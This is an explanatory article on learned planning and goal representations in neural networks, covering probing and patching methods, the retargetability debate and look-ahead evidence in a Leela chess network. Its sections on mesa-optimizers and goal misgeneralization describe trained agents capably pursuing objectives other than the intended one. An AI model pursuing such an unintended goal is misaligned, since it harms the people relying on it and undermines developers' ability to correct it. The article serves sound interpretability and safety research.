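# Learned planning and changeable goals inside trained AI agents

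## What would it mean for a trained network to plan, or to hold a goal that could be changed?

In learned planning, a neural network works out future actions even though its designers never gave it a planning procedure. A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through layers of simple arithmetic, using numerical settings that come from training rather than from a programmer. Traditional chess programs plan using code that somebody wrote to generate moves, follow them forward and score the results. A network that has only learned to act well contains no such code. But researchers have examined the insides of networks that play chess, solve puzzles, cross mazes and write text, and found that some of them work out future moves before acting.

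If a network reliably steers toward some outcome, some part of it may encode that outcome as a goal, and an engineer might be able to replace that goal. But people use "plan" and "goal" loosely, and two groups can study the same kind of network and disagree about whether it searches.

### Networks that act

A policy network takes in a situation and outputs a probability for each possible action. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines a policy network that takes in one board position and outputs a probability for every legal move.

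Many policy networks are trained with reinforcement learning. The agent acts and receives a numerical reward, and the training procedure adjusts the network to make actions that led to more reward more probable. A model-free agent learns this way without being given a planning procedure or a model of its environment (a component that predicts what will follow from an action). The game-playing system MuZero is the usual contrast, since its designers built in a search algorithm that runs on a learned model of the game.

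Training sets a network's weights, the numbers that determine how it transforms any input. Activations are the numbers the network computes while processing a particular input, so they change with each new input. An experimenter can alter the weights, which affects everything the network does afterwards, or alter the activations during a single computation.

In a convolutional network, a type common for images and board games, the activations are arranged in channels, each a grid of numbers laid out like the board. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and cannot pull them. Each of the agent's three main layers has 32 channels of 8 by 8 numbers. Every square of the board therefore has its own column of 32 activations in each layer,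 and a researcher can ask what that column encodes about the square.

### Plans, look-ahead and search

The most exact definitions come from Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. A plan, for them, is simply a sequence of future actions. On its own this is a very weak notion, because any agent that will go on acting has a sequence of future actions in that sense. The work is done by their second definition, of a *causally represented* plan, which has two parts:

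- **Prediction.** A simple model *m* can extract the plan from the network's present state. If *z*ₜ is the network's state now and *s*ₖ a possible later state of the environment, then *m*(*z*ₜ, *s*ₖ) should match, with sufficient accuracy, the action *a*ₖ that the agent takes there.
- **Causality.** Changing *z*ₜ changes what the agent later does, in the way *m* predicts.

The model *m* has to be simple, such as a logistic regression, because a powerful enough model could compute the agent's future moves by itself.

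Taufeeque and colleagues use "search" only for a process that generates several partial or complete plans, evaluates their predicted outcomes and selects the one with the highest value. Look-ahead requires only that the network represent future moves and use them to choose the present one, possibly along a single line of play. Jenner and colleagues make the same distinction and describe their own evidence as evidence of look-ahead, not search.

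Bush and colleagues set three conditions for planning. The agent must form plans and evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and the plans must influence what it does. Older definitions in reinforcement learning required the agent to consult an explicit world model, which would exclude model-free agents. Bush and colleagues drop that requirement and accept any means of predicting consequences.

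The two sets of definitions can classify the same agent differently. An agent might draft one route, detect that a box will get stuck, and repair the draft. It forms a plan, evaluates it and follows it, so it plans in the sense of Bush and colleagues. But it never compares two candidate routes to choose the better one, so on a strict reading it does not search in the sense of Taufeeque and colleagues.

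### Testing claims about a network's inside

The usual first tool is a probe, a small model trained to predict a chosen fact from a network's activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned number and adds up the results. Probes often reach high accuracy, but that accuracy means very little without a baseline.

Bush and colleagues trained probes on a Sokoban agent's activations to predict, for each square, whether the agent would push a box off it again and in which direction. As a baseline, they used a probe that saw only the raw contents of that square. For the answer "never", the baseline scored 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the activation probes scored 0.99. This is weak evidence about the agent, because "never" is the correct answer for most squares and so is easy to guess. The results for "up" are more informative, since the baseline scored zero and the activation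 probes scored between 0.80 and 0.91.

Another baseline is an untrained copy of the network. Belinkov (2021) warns in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, that a probe can decode a good deal of information even from random features. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) describes probes on a network that designs molecules and on a copy with random weights. Across 32,054 molecules, the random copy came within 0.036 of the trained network on every property; for drug-likeness the scores were 0.581 and 0.586. Only the trained network could produce good molecules, so training had changed something that these probes could not detect. In the chess work, by contrast, accuracy was 92% for the trained network and 15% for a random one.

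The probe may also be learning the answers itself rather than reading them from the network. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed training the same probe on arbitrary labels, which it can only memorise, and subtracting its score on those labels from its score on the real ones.

Even if a probe passes all these checks, the network may not use the fact the probe detects. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using about 70,000 pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense. Tense could not help with this task, because it never varied. Yet a probe could use the networks' representations to tell past from present tense 78 to 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Probe accuracy was about the same for networks trained on mixed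 tenses. Much of the information came from ready-made word vectors; in a related experiment that started from random vectors, accuracy fell to between 60 and 63%.

Showing that a network uses a representation requires a causal intervention, in which the experimenter changes something inside the network and checks whether its behaviour changes as the hypothesis predicts. Researchers in this field often use three kinds of intervention.

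Activation patching replaces some of a network's activations with those from another input. Jenner and colleagues take a chess position and a "corrupted" version with one small change, such as an added piece. They run the network on the original position, but replace the activations at one square in one layer with those from the corrupted run. If the preferred move loses probability, the replaced activations carried information the network needed. The choice of corruption matters because, with two very different positions, almost every activation differs and the experiment shows nothing specific about future moves.

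Ablation removes a component's contribution, usually by setting it to zero. If performance drops, the network was relying on the component. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, points out that unchanged behaviour is weaker evidence that the network was not relying on it, because a redundant copy of the information may have taken over.

A steering vector is a fixed set of numbers *v* that the experimenter adds to the activations *h*, giving *h* + α*v*, where α sets the strength. It may come from the average difference between activations in two kinds of situation, or from a probe, since the direction a probe uses to read a fact is a natural candidate for writing it. Taufeeque and colleagues use a careful version of this. For a probe with direction *p*, they make the smallest change that lifts its reading *h*·*p* to a chosen level α:

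*h*′ = *h* + (*p* / ‖*p*‖²) · max(0, α − *h*·*p*)

If the reading is already high enough, nothing changes. Interventions also need baselines. When Bush and colleagues repeated their edits with random vectors of similar size, the agent still took the wanted route about three times in ten in one set of levels. Barez and colleagues note that a steering vector may work through a different pathway from the one the experimenter had in mind, so even a vector that beats such a baseline does not fully explain the behaviour.

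### Two robots and three cases

These tools can show that a network has a plan and follows it. Whether the network also has a changeable goal is a separate question, and a toy example makes the difference easier to see.

Two robots walk to the top right corner of an open 5 by 5 grid. One stores the coordinate (5, 5), compares it with its own position at each step, and moves toward it, sideways first and then vertically. The other stores no destination, only a table with a move for each of the 24 other squares: "right" for the 20 squares in the first four columns and "up" for the four squares below the corner. The two robots take exactly the same steps from any starting square, so nobody could tell which is which by watching them on this grid, however long they watched.

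If somebody overwrites (5, 5) with (1, 1), the robot with the coordinate immediately turns round and walks to the opposite corner, using the same comparison as before. The robot with the table has no coordinate to overwrite, and all 24 of its entries point away from the new corner. Somebody has to change 23 of them, delete the entry for (1, 1), and add one for (5, 5).

In his essay *The ground of optimization*, Alex Flint uses the term retargetability for a property of systems that tend toward a target despite disturbances. A system has this property if a microscopic change would make it tend toward a different target. For a robot that moves a vase, changing a few memory registers is enough. Giving a tree differently shaped leaves would require editing the genetic code in all its cells. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley generally has nothing to edit.

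Applied to trained networks, this gives three cases:

- **The goal is a replaceable value.** Some compact set of activations or weights encodes the target, and the rest of the network works toward whatever it encodes. This is the robot with the coordinate.
- **The goal is built into many goal-specific rules.** The parts that produce the behaviour are there to find, but each presupposes the same target, as the entries in the table do.
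- **The goal is visible only in behaviour.** An observer can sum up what the system does by naming an outcome, yet nothing inside encodes it. A network might turn away from walls and keep moving along corridors, and so end up in a corner that none of its reactions is about.

A goal representation is a set of activations or weights that encodes what the agent is steering toward and that its behaviour depends on. An agent is retargetable if a small change to that representation, with everything else left as it is, lets it competently pursue a different goal. A steering vector that shifts a maze-solving agent a few squares to the left influences the agent but doesn't give it a new destination. Changing a plan is also different from changing a goal. An edit that makes a Sokoban agent take a longer route still leaves it pushing the same boxes onto the same targets. A proposal to align AI systems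 by "retargeting the search" requires them to be retargetable in this sense.

Real networks need not fit only one case. A network might store a replaceable target for nearby destinations and rely on fixed habits for distant ones. Failing to find a goal representation is poor evidence that none exists, since the probe may have been designed to detect the wrong thing.

### Learned optimizers and misdirected competence

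AI safety researchers approached these questions through the related idea of a mesa-optimizer. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a system an optimizer if it internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective explicitly represented inside it. A mesa-optimizer is a trained network that is itself an optimizer. Training optimizes the network for one objective, but the network may optimize for another, its mesa-objective, which no programmer wrote.

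Behaviour alone does not show whether a system meets this definition. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it runs no optimization; the person who designed it did. The robot with the table fails the test for the same reason. Strictly, the robot with the coordinate fails too, because it compares two positions and steps without generating any alternatives. A goal can therefore be easy to replace in a system that does not search, while a system that does search might score its candidates with tangled rules that nobody could replace all at once. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search gives enough structure to expect coherent objectives, but they concede that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for that.

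They also give a simple example of how the two objectives might differ. An agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. If it is then placed among blue doors and red objects that are not doors, it may go to the doors or, just as skilfully, to the red objects, because training rewarded both policies equally.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues produced failures of this sort in simple video games in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They define goal misgeneralization as occurring when an agent earns low reward in a new environment because it still acts capably but appears to optimize something other than the reward it was meant to pursue. They count an agent as acting capably if a mixture of goal-directed agents explains its path better than a mixture of unoptimized devices does. This is a test of behaviour, so an agent can misgeneralize in any of the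 three cases, whether or not it is a mesa-optimizer.

The form a goal takes in a network matters for AI safety because it determines how developers could correct a capable system with the wrong goal. They could find and change a replaceable value, but if the goal is spread over many rules, or visible only in behaviour, they would probably have to retrain the system and test it again. Correcting such a system matters because, as Langosco and colleagues argue, an incompetent agent risks only accidents, while an agent that capably pursues the wrong goal can use its abilities to bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes.

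## Why expect training to produce a search process with a replaceable target, and why doubt it?

Developers can replace a goal only if training has put one in the network. People debated how likely that is well before they had much evidence. Hubinger and colleagues argued from theory in 2019 because they expected mesa-optimizers to appear mainly in more advanced systems than existed then.

### Varied tasks and short programs

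Hubinger and colleagues start from the premise that good behaviour requires ruling out bad options, and that the amount of work available for this is limited. They measure the work in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining options. The training procedure can do the work in advance by tuning the network's reactions, or the network can do it on the spot by searching for a good action. Work done in advance has to cover every situation the network might meet, while a search can focus entirely on the current one.

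A small formula makes the trade-off explicit. Suppose the environment comes in *N* variants, each of which needs a completely different policy, and training has *P* bits to spend. Building a network that can do *x* bits of optimization for itself uses up *f*(*x*) of them, and the rest is spread over the variants. Each variant then gets

(*P* − *f*(*x*)) / *N* + *x*

and the model assumes that training picks the *x* that makes this total largest. Take some made-up numbers, *P* = 100 and *f*(*x*) = *x*². With a single variant the best choice is *x* = 0.5, and the total of 100.25 hardly improves on the 100 bits that tuning alone would give. With 20 variants the best choice is *x* = 10. That spends the whole budget on building the optimizer, and each variant gets 10 bits, against 5 from tuning alone.

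Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions. The most doubtful assumption is probably that the variants have nothing in common. Two chess positions or two mazes usually share a lot, so a heuristic tuned once can help in both, which weakens the case for search at run time.

They also argue that search could arise as a form of compression, because training tends to favour simple solutions and a search procedure can be a short description of very complicated behaviour. A list of every turn in one long maze takes up a lot of space, but a program that finds a path through any maze is fairly short. If the pressure toward short programs were strong enough, training on that one maze could produce a general maze-solver.

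The 5 by 5 grid shows the same saving. A robot that must walk to any square it is given could use a table, but the table would need 24 entries for each of 25 destinations, or 600 in total. On a 10 by 10 grid, it would need 9,900. A single route-finder that compares the robot's position with the destination works for every goal on either grid, and the destination is a replaceable value.

But the saving depends on having many destinations. If the robot only ever has to reach the top right corner, its 24 entries shrink to "go right until you reach the wall, then go up". That rule is shorter than the route-finder and has no coordinate to overwrite. In this example, then, simplicity favours a replaceable target only when training varies the target.

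Hubinger and colleagues list several other obstacles to learned search. Simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so a network doesn't need search there. A penalty on running time favors heuristics worked out during training. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes the weights in small steps that mostly have to improve performance, and half a search algorithm may be no better than none. They call this problem reachability. Search should be easier for recurrent networks, which carry information from one time step to the next, because they have longer to finish a computation.

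### A search that accepts any goal

A learned search process could still have an objective that can't be replaced. The alignment researcher John Wentworth (posting as johnswentworth, 2022) argues in *What's General-Purpose Search* that search would accept new goals. He defines general-purpose search as a process that takes a problem or goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that solves the problem or scores well on the goal.

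This is deliberately looser than defining search as generating several plans and choosing the best. Wentworth thought that many people who doubted learned search had in mind a wasteful process of proposing whole plans and discarding most of them. Somebody planning a trip to the shops instead notices that time is scarce, finds a gap in the calendar, and then chooses a shop near wherever they will be. Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, suggested in the comments that "general-purpose planning" might be a better name.

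Wentworth expects a learned search process to be retargetable because good search breaks problems into smaller ones. To find a route from Los Angeles to Seattle, a program can first look for routes from Los Angeles to Sacramento or San Francisco. The same procedure can solve these smaller problems, but only if it accepts destinations other than Seattle.

Efficient search also needs heuristics, and heuristics specific to one goal would be useless for a new one. Wentworth answers that heuristics tend to depend much more on the environment than on the goal. One general way to produce them is to ignore some of a problem's constraints. If you ignore the walls of a maze, the shortest path is a straight line, so straight-line distance is a rough guide to which way to explore first. This guide works for any start and finish. Similarly, someone who is always short of time can begin with the calendar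 whether they are planning a meeting or a holiday.

He also gives a version of the compression argument. If a policy needs fewer of a network's parameters, the rest are free to vary, so more parameter settings implement that policy and training is more likely to find one. Training should therefore favour reusable parts over many specialised ones, provided the training problems vary enough.

Ivan Vendrov, who had argued that gradient descent does not select for inner search, disputed this step. He said that training with weight decay (a penalty on large weights) favours numerically small weights, which need not amount to a short program. He also pointed out that engineers could shrink models like GPT-3 only about twofold before performance dropped sharply, which suggests that most of the parameters were doing something. Lucius Bushnaq replied that small weights and simple programs might be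 nearly equivalent, and Vendrov agreed that this would matter a great deal if true.

Vendrov found the argument about general ways of producing heuristics persuasive, and moved substantially toward expecting learned search. But he thought the argument from subproblems applied only to recurrent networks. A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, passes its input through a fixed stack of layers, each with different weights. It cannot call one stored procedure repeatedly within a single pass, so it has to learn the procedure again in every layer that uses it.

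### What a general agent must know

Richens, Abel and colleagues proved in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment.

The environment in the theorem has finitely many states and at least two actions, its rules never change, and every state can be reached from every other. The agent sees the whole state, and it receives a goal along with it. Goals are sequences of up to *n* subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. For each goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. Let *P* be the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. Then somebody who only observes which actions the agent picks for which goals can work out an estimate *P̂* with

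|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For *P* = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.105 when *n* = 51 and about 0.033 when *n* = 501.

The proof has the agent bet on how often an outcome with probability *P* will occur in *m* tries. Starting with action A wins the bet if the outcome occurs at most *k* times, and starting with action B wins if it occurs more than *k* times. A competent agent chooses the action more likely to win. As *k* rises, its choice switches from B to A near *k* = *mP*, so the switching point gives an estimate of *P*.

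Richens and colleagues also tried this on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's conditions, but the estimates were still good on average and improved as the agents mastered longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) later extended the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment and to agents that choose actions partly at random. The theorem's conditions exclude agents that pursue only the immediate results of their next action, because nobody can recover anything about the environment's probabilities from such an agent's choices, even if those choices are perfect.

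The theorem is good evidence that general agents have world models, but it has no bearing on whether they keep their goals in one place. It takes the goal as an input, so it doesn't cover an agent with one permanent goal. Richens and colleagues also point out that they prove only that a world model exists in the agent's policy, not that the agent plans with it. The proof depends only on the agent's choices, so even an impossibly large table with the right action for every goal and history would count as containing a world model.

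### One permanent goal, or a routine with many

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, pressed Wentworth on this point in an online exchange. He thought that people who talked about search inside a network might mean either of two designs:

- **A search routine inside a larger system.** The system decides on a subgoal, hands it to the routine, and carries out the plan that comes back. The subgoals keep changing, so the routine has to accept many of them.
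- **A search with one permanent goal.** The whole system is the search. It takes in the current situation, looks for the plan that does best by its one objective, and performs the first action of that plan.

Shah argues that we shouldn't expect a general search in the permanent-goal design, because the goal never changes. Heuristics that work only for that goal would always help, so gradient descent would not select against them. For example, a search that always heads for the same corner of a grid with walls would run faster with a stored list of every square's distance from that corner. If an engineer then overwrote the destination, the stored distances would keep steering the search toward the old corner. Another participant in these discussions gave the example of Stockfish, a chess program whose search relies on heuristics for judging who is winning. Those heuristics would be of little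 use for finding moves that keep as many pawns as possible.

In the design with a search routine, the routine is retargetable, but another part of the system keeps choosing its targets, so an edit to one subgoal would last only until that part chose the next. Shah asked whether Wentworth meant to replace that part with a fixed goal. He also asked why, if the system would be just as capable after the change, gradient descent had not already made it, with reward as the fixed goal.

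Wentworth answered that he had roughly the search routine in mind, but with much of the choosing happening inside the search, because it calls itself on subproblems. An engineer would replace only the goal of the outermost call and let the search set its own subgoals. Shah agreed that a network could plausibly learn this, and saw no strong reason why retargeting it would fail. He still expected real systems to be tuned closely to what they were trained on, with search playing a fairly minor role.

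Shah also doubted that anyone could easily retarget an adult human's search, even with full access to edit the brain. Wentworth thought it was basically possible, and mentioned an acquaintance whose job had included building a prototype office and finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice. But he conceded that most people spend most of their time acting on stored solutions, which is quite close to Shah's view. They still disagreed mainly about how much a capable system relies on search.

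### Many goals, each with its own triggers

Shah's objection still allows for a single goal. Shard theory, which Turner developed with Quintin Pope, drops that assumption too. The Alignment Forum's overview, *Shard Theory*, defines shards as "contextually activated, behavior-steering computations in neural networks", whether biological or artificial. When a shard leads to reward, training strengthens its circuits, making it more likely to activate in similar situations.

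*The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, gives a human example. When a person sees a friend smile and finds it rewarding, the brain strengthens the thoughts that came just before, such as deciding to meet the friend or to tell a joke. After enough such events, the person develops a tendency to favour friendship in their decisions, which becomes active when the context suits it.

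A shard that formed around drinking juice could favour any plan that the agent expects to end in juice, including plans it has never tried, so a shard can be much more than a reflex. Shard theory is therefore compatible with an agent that plans and has a good model of the world. But under shard theory, the agent's plans need not all serve one objective that stays the same in every situation. The agent might have several goal representations whose influence depends on where it is and what it can see.

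Some critics think this adds little to the ordinary view that networks are collections of heuristics. Others think the arrangement would not last in a capable agent. An agent that noticed its goals conflicted might work out a compromise and pursue it everywhere, or one group of shards might come to dominate the rest. Experiments on small game-playing networks can't do much to settle this second criticism, because it concerns agents that can reflect on their own goals.

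### Can gradient descent find search at all?

All of this matters only if gradient descent can find a search algorithm. Researchers have mostly studied whether it can using path-finding puzzles, where they know exactly how many steps a solution needs.

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, trained a six-layer transformer on trees with 16 nodes. Each prompt listed the tree's connections in random order, followed by a goal and the root, and the network had to write the path from the root to the goal. It wrote the path exactly right for 99.7% of 15,000 unseen trees.

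The network works backwards from the goal. Its first layer links the two ends of each connection in the tree and copies the goal to the position where the network will write its next step. A linear probe for the goal at that position scored 0.03 before this layer and 1.00 after it. Each later layer finds the parent of the node it has reached, so the network can climb five levels in one pass. To check this, Brinkmann and colleagues replaced each layer's output with the output from a different tree that had the same node at that height above the goal. The network performed nearly as well as before on paths of up to five steps. On longer paths it also climbs from several other nodes in parallel and joins the resulting path segments, and as a fallback it avoids dead ends one step ahead.

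This fits Wentworth's picture fairly well, since the goal changed with every tree during training and the network learned to store it as a separate value. But the prompt supplied the goal, so the network didn't have to develop its own. Climbing a tree also involves no choice between alternatives, because every node has only one parent, so it barely counts as search under the stricter definitions.

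*Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) dealt with trees. Graphs are harder because they have loops, dead ends and often several ways forward. In *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (November 2026), Ma and Sojoudi proved that transformers can learn depth-first search on graphs. In depth-first search, a program moves to an unvisited neighbour and backs up when there are none left.

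Two layers are enough for this. One component of the second layer scores unvisited neighbours, and another gives a lower score to the node the search came from, so the network retreats only when it has nothing new to try. With more layers, a network can also check before each move whether the target is close. For *k* layers, with *k* at least 3, Ma and Sojoudi constructed a network with a look-ahead horizon of

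*L* = 1 + 2^(*k* − 3)

Three layers give a lookahead of 2 steps, six give 9, and ten give 129. The lookahead grows this quickly because each added layer doubles it. If every node already has a record of what lies within *r* steps, adding the records of the nodes *r* steps away extends a node's own record to 2*r* steps.

The part of the proof about learning covers much less. It applies only to the two-layer network, with the first layer and parts of the second fixed in advance. The training data were relabelled copies of one small graph and correct search moves, including backtracking. The network learns a rule from these that works on every graph with the same number of nodes. But Ma and Sojoudi built the look-ahead networks by hand and did not show that training would find them. In the two-layer search, the target determines only when the search stops, not which way the network goes.

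Learning is harder for a network trained only on final answers. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) used star-shaped graphs, in which several branches of equal length lead out from a centre. The network has to name the first step toward a target at the end of one branch. Because the branches look alike near the centre, it has to trace the right one internally, in a single pass, and it gets no credit for tracing only part of it.

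When every training puzzle had the same depth, small transformers learned to plan three steps but not four. The much larger GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five after further training. GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, reached seven from examples in its prompt, with its written reasoning switched off. Models trained on five-step puzzles could solve some eight-step ones, yet models trained directly on six, seven or eight steps never did better than guessing. So these models could carry out deeper plans than they could discover in training. Xu and colleagues contrast this with earlier work in which small transformers handled at least 15 steps after training on a mixture of shallow and deep puzzles. When they let models write out the intermediate steps, the models learned to solve 20-step puzzles within 20 training updates.

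This is the reachability problem that Hubinger and colleagues described, and size alone doesn't remove it. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) reports that small transformers of a fixed size became vanishingly unlikely to learn the task as the graphs grew, and that larger models showed the same pattern. A mixture of easy and hard problems seems to help, since a network can learn a short search first and then extend it. Agents that train on games often get such a mixture, so they may be more likely to learn search than the networks that Xu and colleagues trained on one depth at a time.

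### What an experimenter should find

These writers' views imply different results for the same experiment, although the writers did not agree on a test. A researcher would find the best candidate for a goal representation in a capable agent, overwrite it with a new goal, and measure how well the agent pursues that goal in unfamiliar situations. The useful comparison is with an agent trained on the new goal from the start.

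If Wentworth is right, an experimenter should find a compact goal that feeds into planning machinery the agent uses for many purposes. After the goal is edited, the agent should pursue the new one about as skilfully as the old one, because its heuristics describe the environment and so remain valid. If Hubinger and colleagues are also right, search should be more common in agents trained on more varied tasks and in recurrent networks.

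If Shah is right, the experimenter may well find some search, but most of the agent's skill will come from mechanisms tuned to its training. An agent whose goal has been edited would then pursue the new goal clumsily or keep drifting back toward the old one. If the network has a search routine with changing subgoals, an edit to one subgoal should last only until the system sets the next.

Shard theory predicts that an agent has several goal representations, each of which influences the agent's behaviour in some situations but has little effect in others. Editing one should change behaviour mainly in the situations where that shard is active, so no single edit would redirect the agent to a new goal in every situation.

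## Does a chess network consider future moves before choosing one?

Researchers designed the path-finding puzzles above so that a network could solve them only by tracing several steps. In many chess positions, however, a player can find a good move by rule of thumb, so a network with enough such rules might play well without representing any future moves. The most detailed evidence on whether a chess network considers future moves comes from Leela Chess Zero, a program its developers built to win games, not to study planning.

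### A network trained to match a search

Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and other board games. It combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search, a hand-written algorithm that follows many lines of play and keeps statistics on each. The network has two main outputs. Its policy head gives a probability for each legal move, and its value head predicts whether the player to move will win, draw or lose.

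Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, set out how the search uses these outputs. From each position *s* it follows the move *a* with the highest value of

*Q*(*s*, *a*) + *c* · *P*(*s*, *a*) · √*N*(*s*) / (1 + *N*(*s*, *a*))

*P* is the policy head's probability for the move, and *N*(*s*, *a*) is the number of times the search has visited it. *N*(*s*) is the total number of visits to all moves from that position. *Q* is the average value of the positions the search has reached through the move, and *c* is a factor that grows slowly. Early on, the search mostly visits moves that the policy head rates highly. A sacrifice with a low *P* gets few visits at first, but if those visits reveal a forced mate, its *Q* rises and it gets most of the later visits. Leela then plays the move with the most visits.

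Training also pushes the policy head's probabilities toward each move's share of these visits, so the policy head would learn to rate that sacrifice higher. Jenner and colleagues studied a version that learned from searches by an earlier Leela network. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that such a search usually takes hundreds of network evaluations per position, and the policy network has to approximate the result in a single pass. Looking ahead internally would help, but so would better rules of thumb, and we can't tell from the training method alone which the network learned.

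Jenner and colleagues removed the search and kept only the policy network, which still plays well. A bot that used only the policy of a slightly smaller Leela network reached a rating above 2600 on Lichess, a free chess site, which is below the best human players but far above most amateurs. Newer networks are stronger. In a tournament without search, which used a different rating scale, Monroe and colleagues' 191-million-parameter network scored 2374, while an older Leela network of about the same size scored 2096.

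The network that Jenner and colleagues studied is a transformer with 15 layers and, by their count, 109 million parameters (Sandmann and colleagues count about 95 million). It treats each of the 64 squares as a token, which in a language model is a word or part of one. Each square has its own 768 activations, which every layer updates.

Squares exchange information through attention heads, 24 in each layer. For every pair of squares, a head computes a weight that determines how much one square's column takes in from the other's. That makes 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights per head, and about 1.5 million across all 360 heads. The final score for a move depends only on the columns of the square the piece leaves and its target square, where it lands. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network might store future moves on the squares those moves involve, too.

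### How they chose the puzzles

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess. Each has a single winning move and comes with the best line of play for both sides. They count each player's turn as one move, so the player solving the puzzle makes the first, third and fifth moves, and the opponent makes the second and fourth.

Rules of thumb are enough for many of these puzzles. To remove the easy ones, Jenner and colleagues used a much weaker Leela network with only 390,000 parameters. They kept a puzzle only if it met three conditions:

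- The weak network gave no more than 10% probability to any of the player's correct moves.
- The full network gave at least 50% to each of those moves.
- The weak network gave at least 50% to the opponent's reply, which suggests that the reply is more or less forced.

About 22,500 puzzles, or one in forty, remained. Sandmann and colleagues describe the same filter with cutoffs of 5% for the player's first move and 70% for the reply, so the exact thresholds are a little uncertain.

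In Jenner and colleagues' running example, White plays a knight to g6, where a black pawn has to capture it. The capture takes the pawn off the h-file, and White's rook moves from d4 to h4 and gives checkmate. The knight move loses a piece unless the rook move follows, so if the network looks ahead, information about h4 should affect its decision to play the knight to g6.

Activation patching needs a second, altered position. Jenner and colleagues generated a few hundred candidates for each puzzle by adding a pawn, removing a pawn, or moving another piece to an empty square. They kept alterations that cut the full network's probability for the correct move to below 10% but barely changed the weak network's probability for it. They also discarded any that made the position clearly better for the player, because these often create a different, even stronger move. From the rest, they picked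 the alteration that changed the weak network's probabilities least. Such an alteration spoils the solution in a way the weak network doesn't detect, and look-ahead is most likely to matter in these cases.

The original network also takes the previous seven positions of a game as input. Jenner and colleagues retrained it slightly to work without them, because otherwise they would have had to invent a plausible history for every board they altered.

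### The square where the rook will land

In the example, the altered square is h6. Jenner and colleagues patched every square in every layer, one at a time. Patching did the most damage at h6 in an early layer, at h4 in a middle layer, and at g6 in a late layer.

The results for h6 and g6 are unsurprising because the two inputs differ only at h6, and the network computes the knight move's score partly from g6. Nothing in the architecture makes the third move's target square important, but that square stood out clearly in the middle layers over the whole set of puzzles.

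Jenner and colleagues measured the damage in log odds. If the network gives a move probability *p*, its log odds are ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), so a move at 50% has log odds of 0. In layer 10, replacing the column at the third move's target square lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average. For a move that started at 50%, the new odds are

*e*^(−1.88) ≈ 0.153, which gives a probability of 0.153 / 1.153 ≈ 13%

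For comparison, Jenner and colleagues took the most damaging square in each puzzle other than the altered square and the target squares of the first and third moves. The average drop was 0.55, which would take a move from 50% to about 37%. This comparison is demanding because it uses the worst of about 61 squares every time. A drop of 1.88 doesn't always change the network's choice, since a move that started at 90% would still have about 58%.

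The opponent's reply had no similar effect. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may be too obvious in these puzzles to need much representation. The network may instead represent the reply, but removing the opponent's best answer does not lower its evaluation of the first move.

### Attention heads that connect the moves

If h4 holds information that the network needs for choosing a move to g6, that information has to reach g6. Jenner and colleagues patched the output of each of the 360 attention heads in turn, and head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had a much larger average effect than any other. In 29.8% of puzzles, the largest of its 4,096 attention weights was the one that carries information from the third move's target square (h4 in the example) to the first move's target square (g6).

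They then set only this weight to zero. In more than 10% of puzzles, the log odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18%. Setting all of the head's other 4,095 weights to zero had a much smaller effect. The timing also fits, since the third move's square matters most around layers 10 and 11, and the first move's square matters most after layer 12.

But in most puzzles, removing the weight did less damage than that, so L12H12 can't be the only route. Sandmann and colleagues found that another head, L13H3, partly backs it up. They tested this on 2,068 puzzles where patching had shown look-ahead and where the network ranks the solution first just before the last layer but not in its final choice. Cutting the weight in L12H12 displaced the solution from first place in 29.9% of these puzzles, and also cutting the matching weight in L13H3 raised this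 to 44.4%. Cutting each head's strongest other weight instead displaced the solution in only 7.5%.

Looking ahead also involves working out what a future move would achieve. Jenner and colleagues found "piece-movement heads", whose attention follows the way a particular piece moves: 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. A rook head, for example, mainly connects squares that share a row or column. They suspected that the network uses these heads to work out what a piece could do from its future square.

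To test this, the researchers blocked information flowing out of the third move's target square, but only in the heads for the piece that makes that move. If a rook moves from d4 to h4, for example, they cut every connection out of h4 in the rook heads except the one to d4. The network can still represent the move, but it is less able to represent what the rook would attack from h4. The blocking lowered the log odds of the correct move by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces or blocking a random square had little effect.

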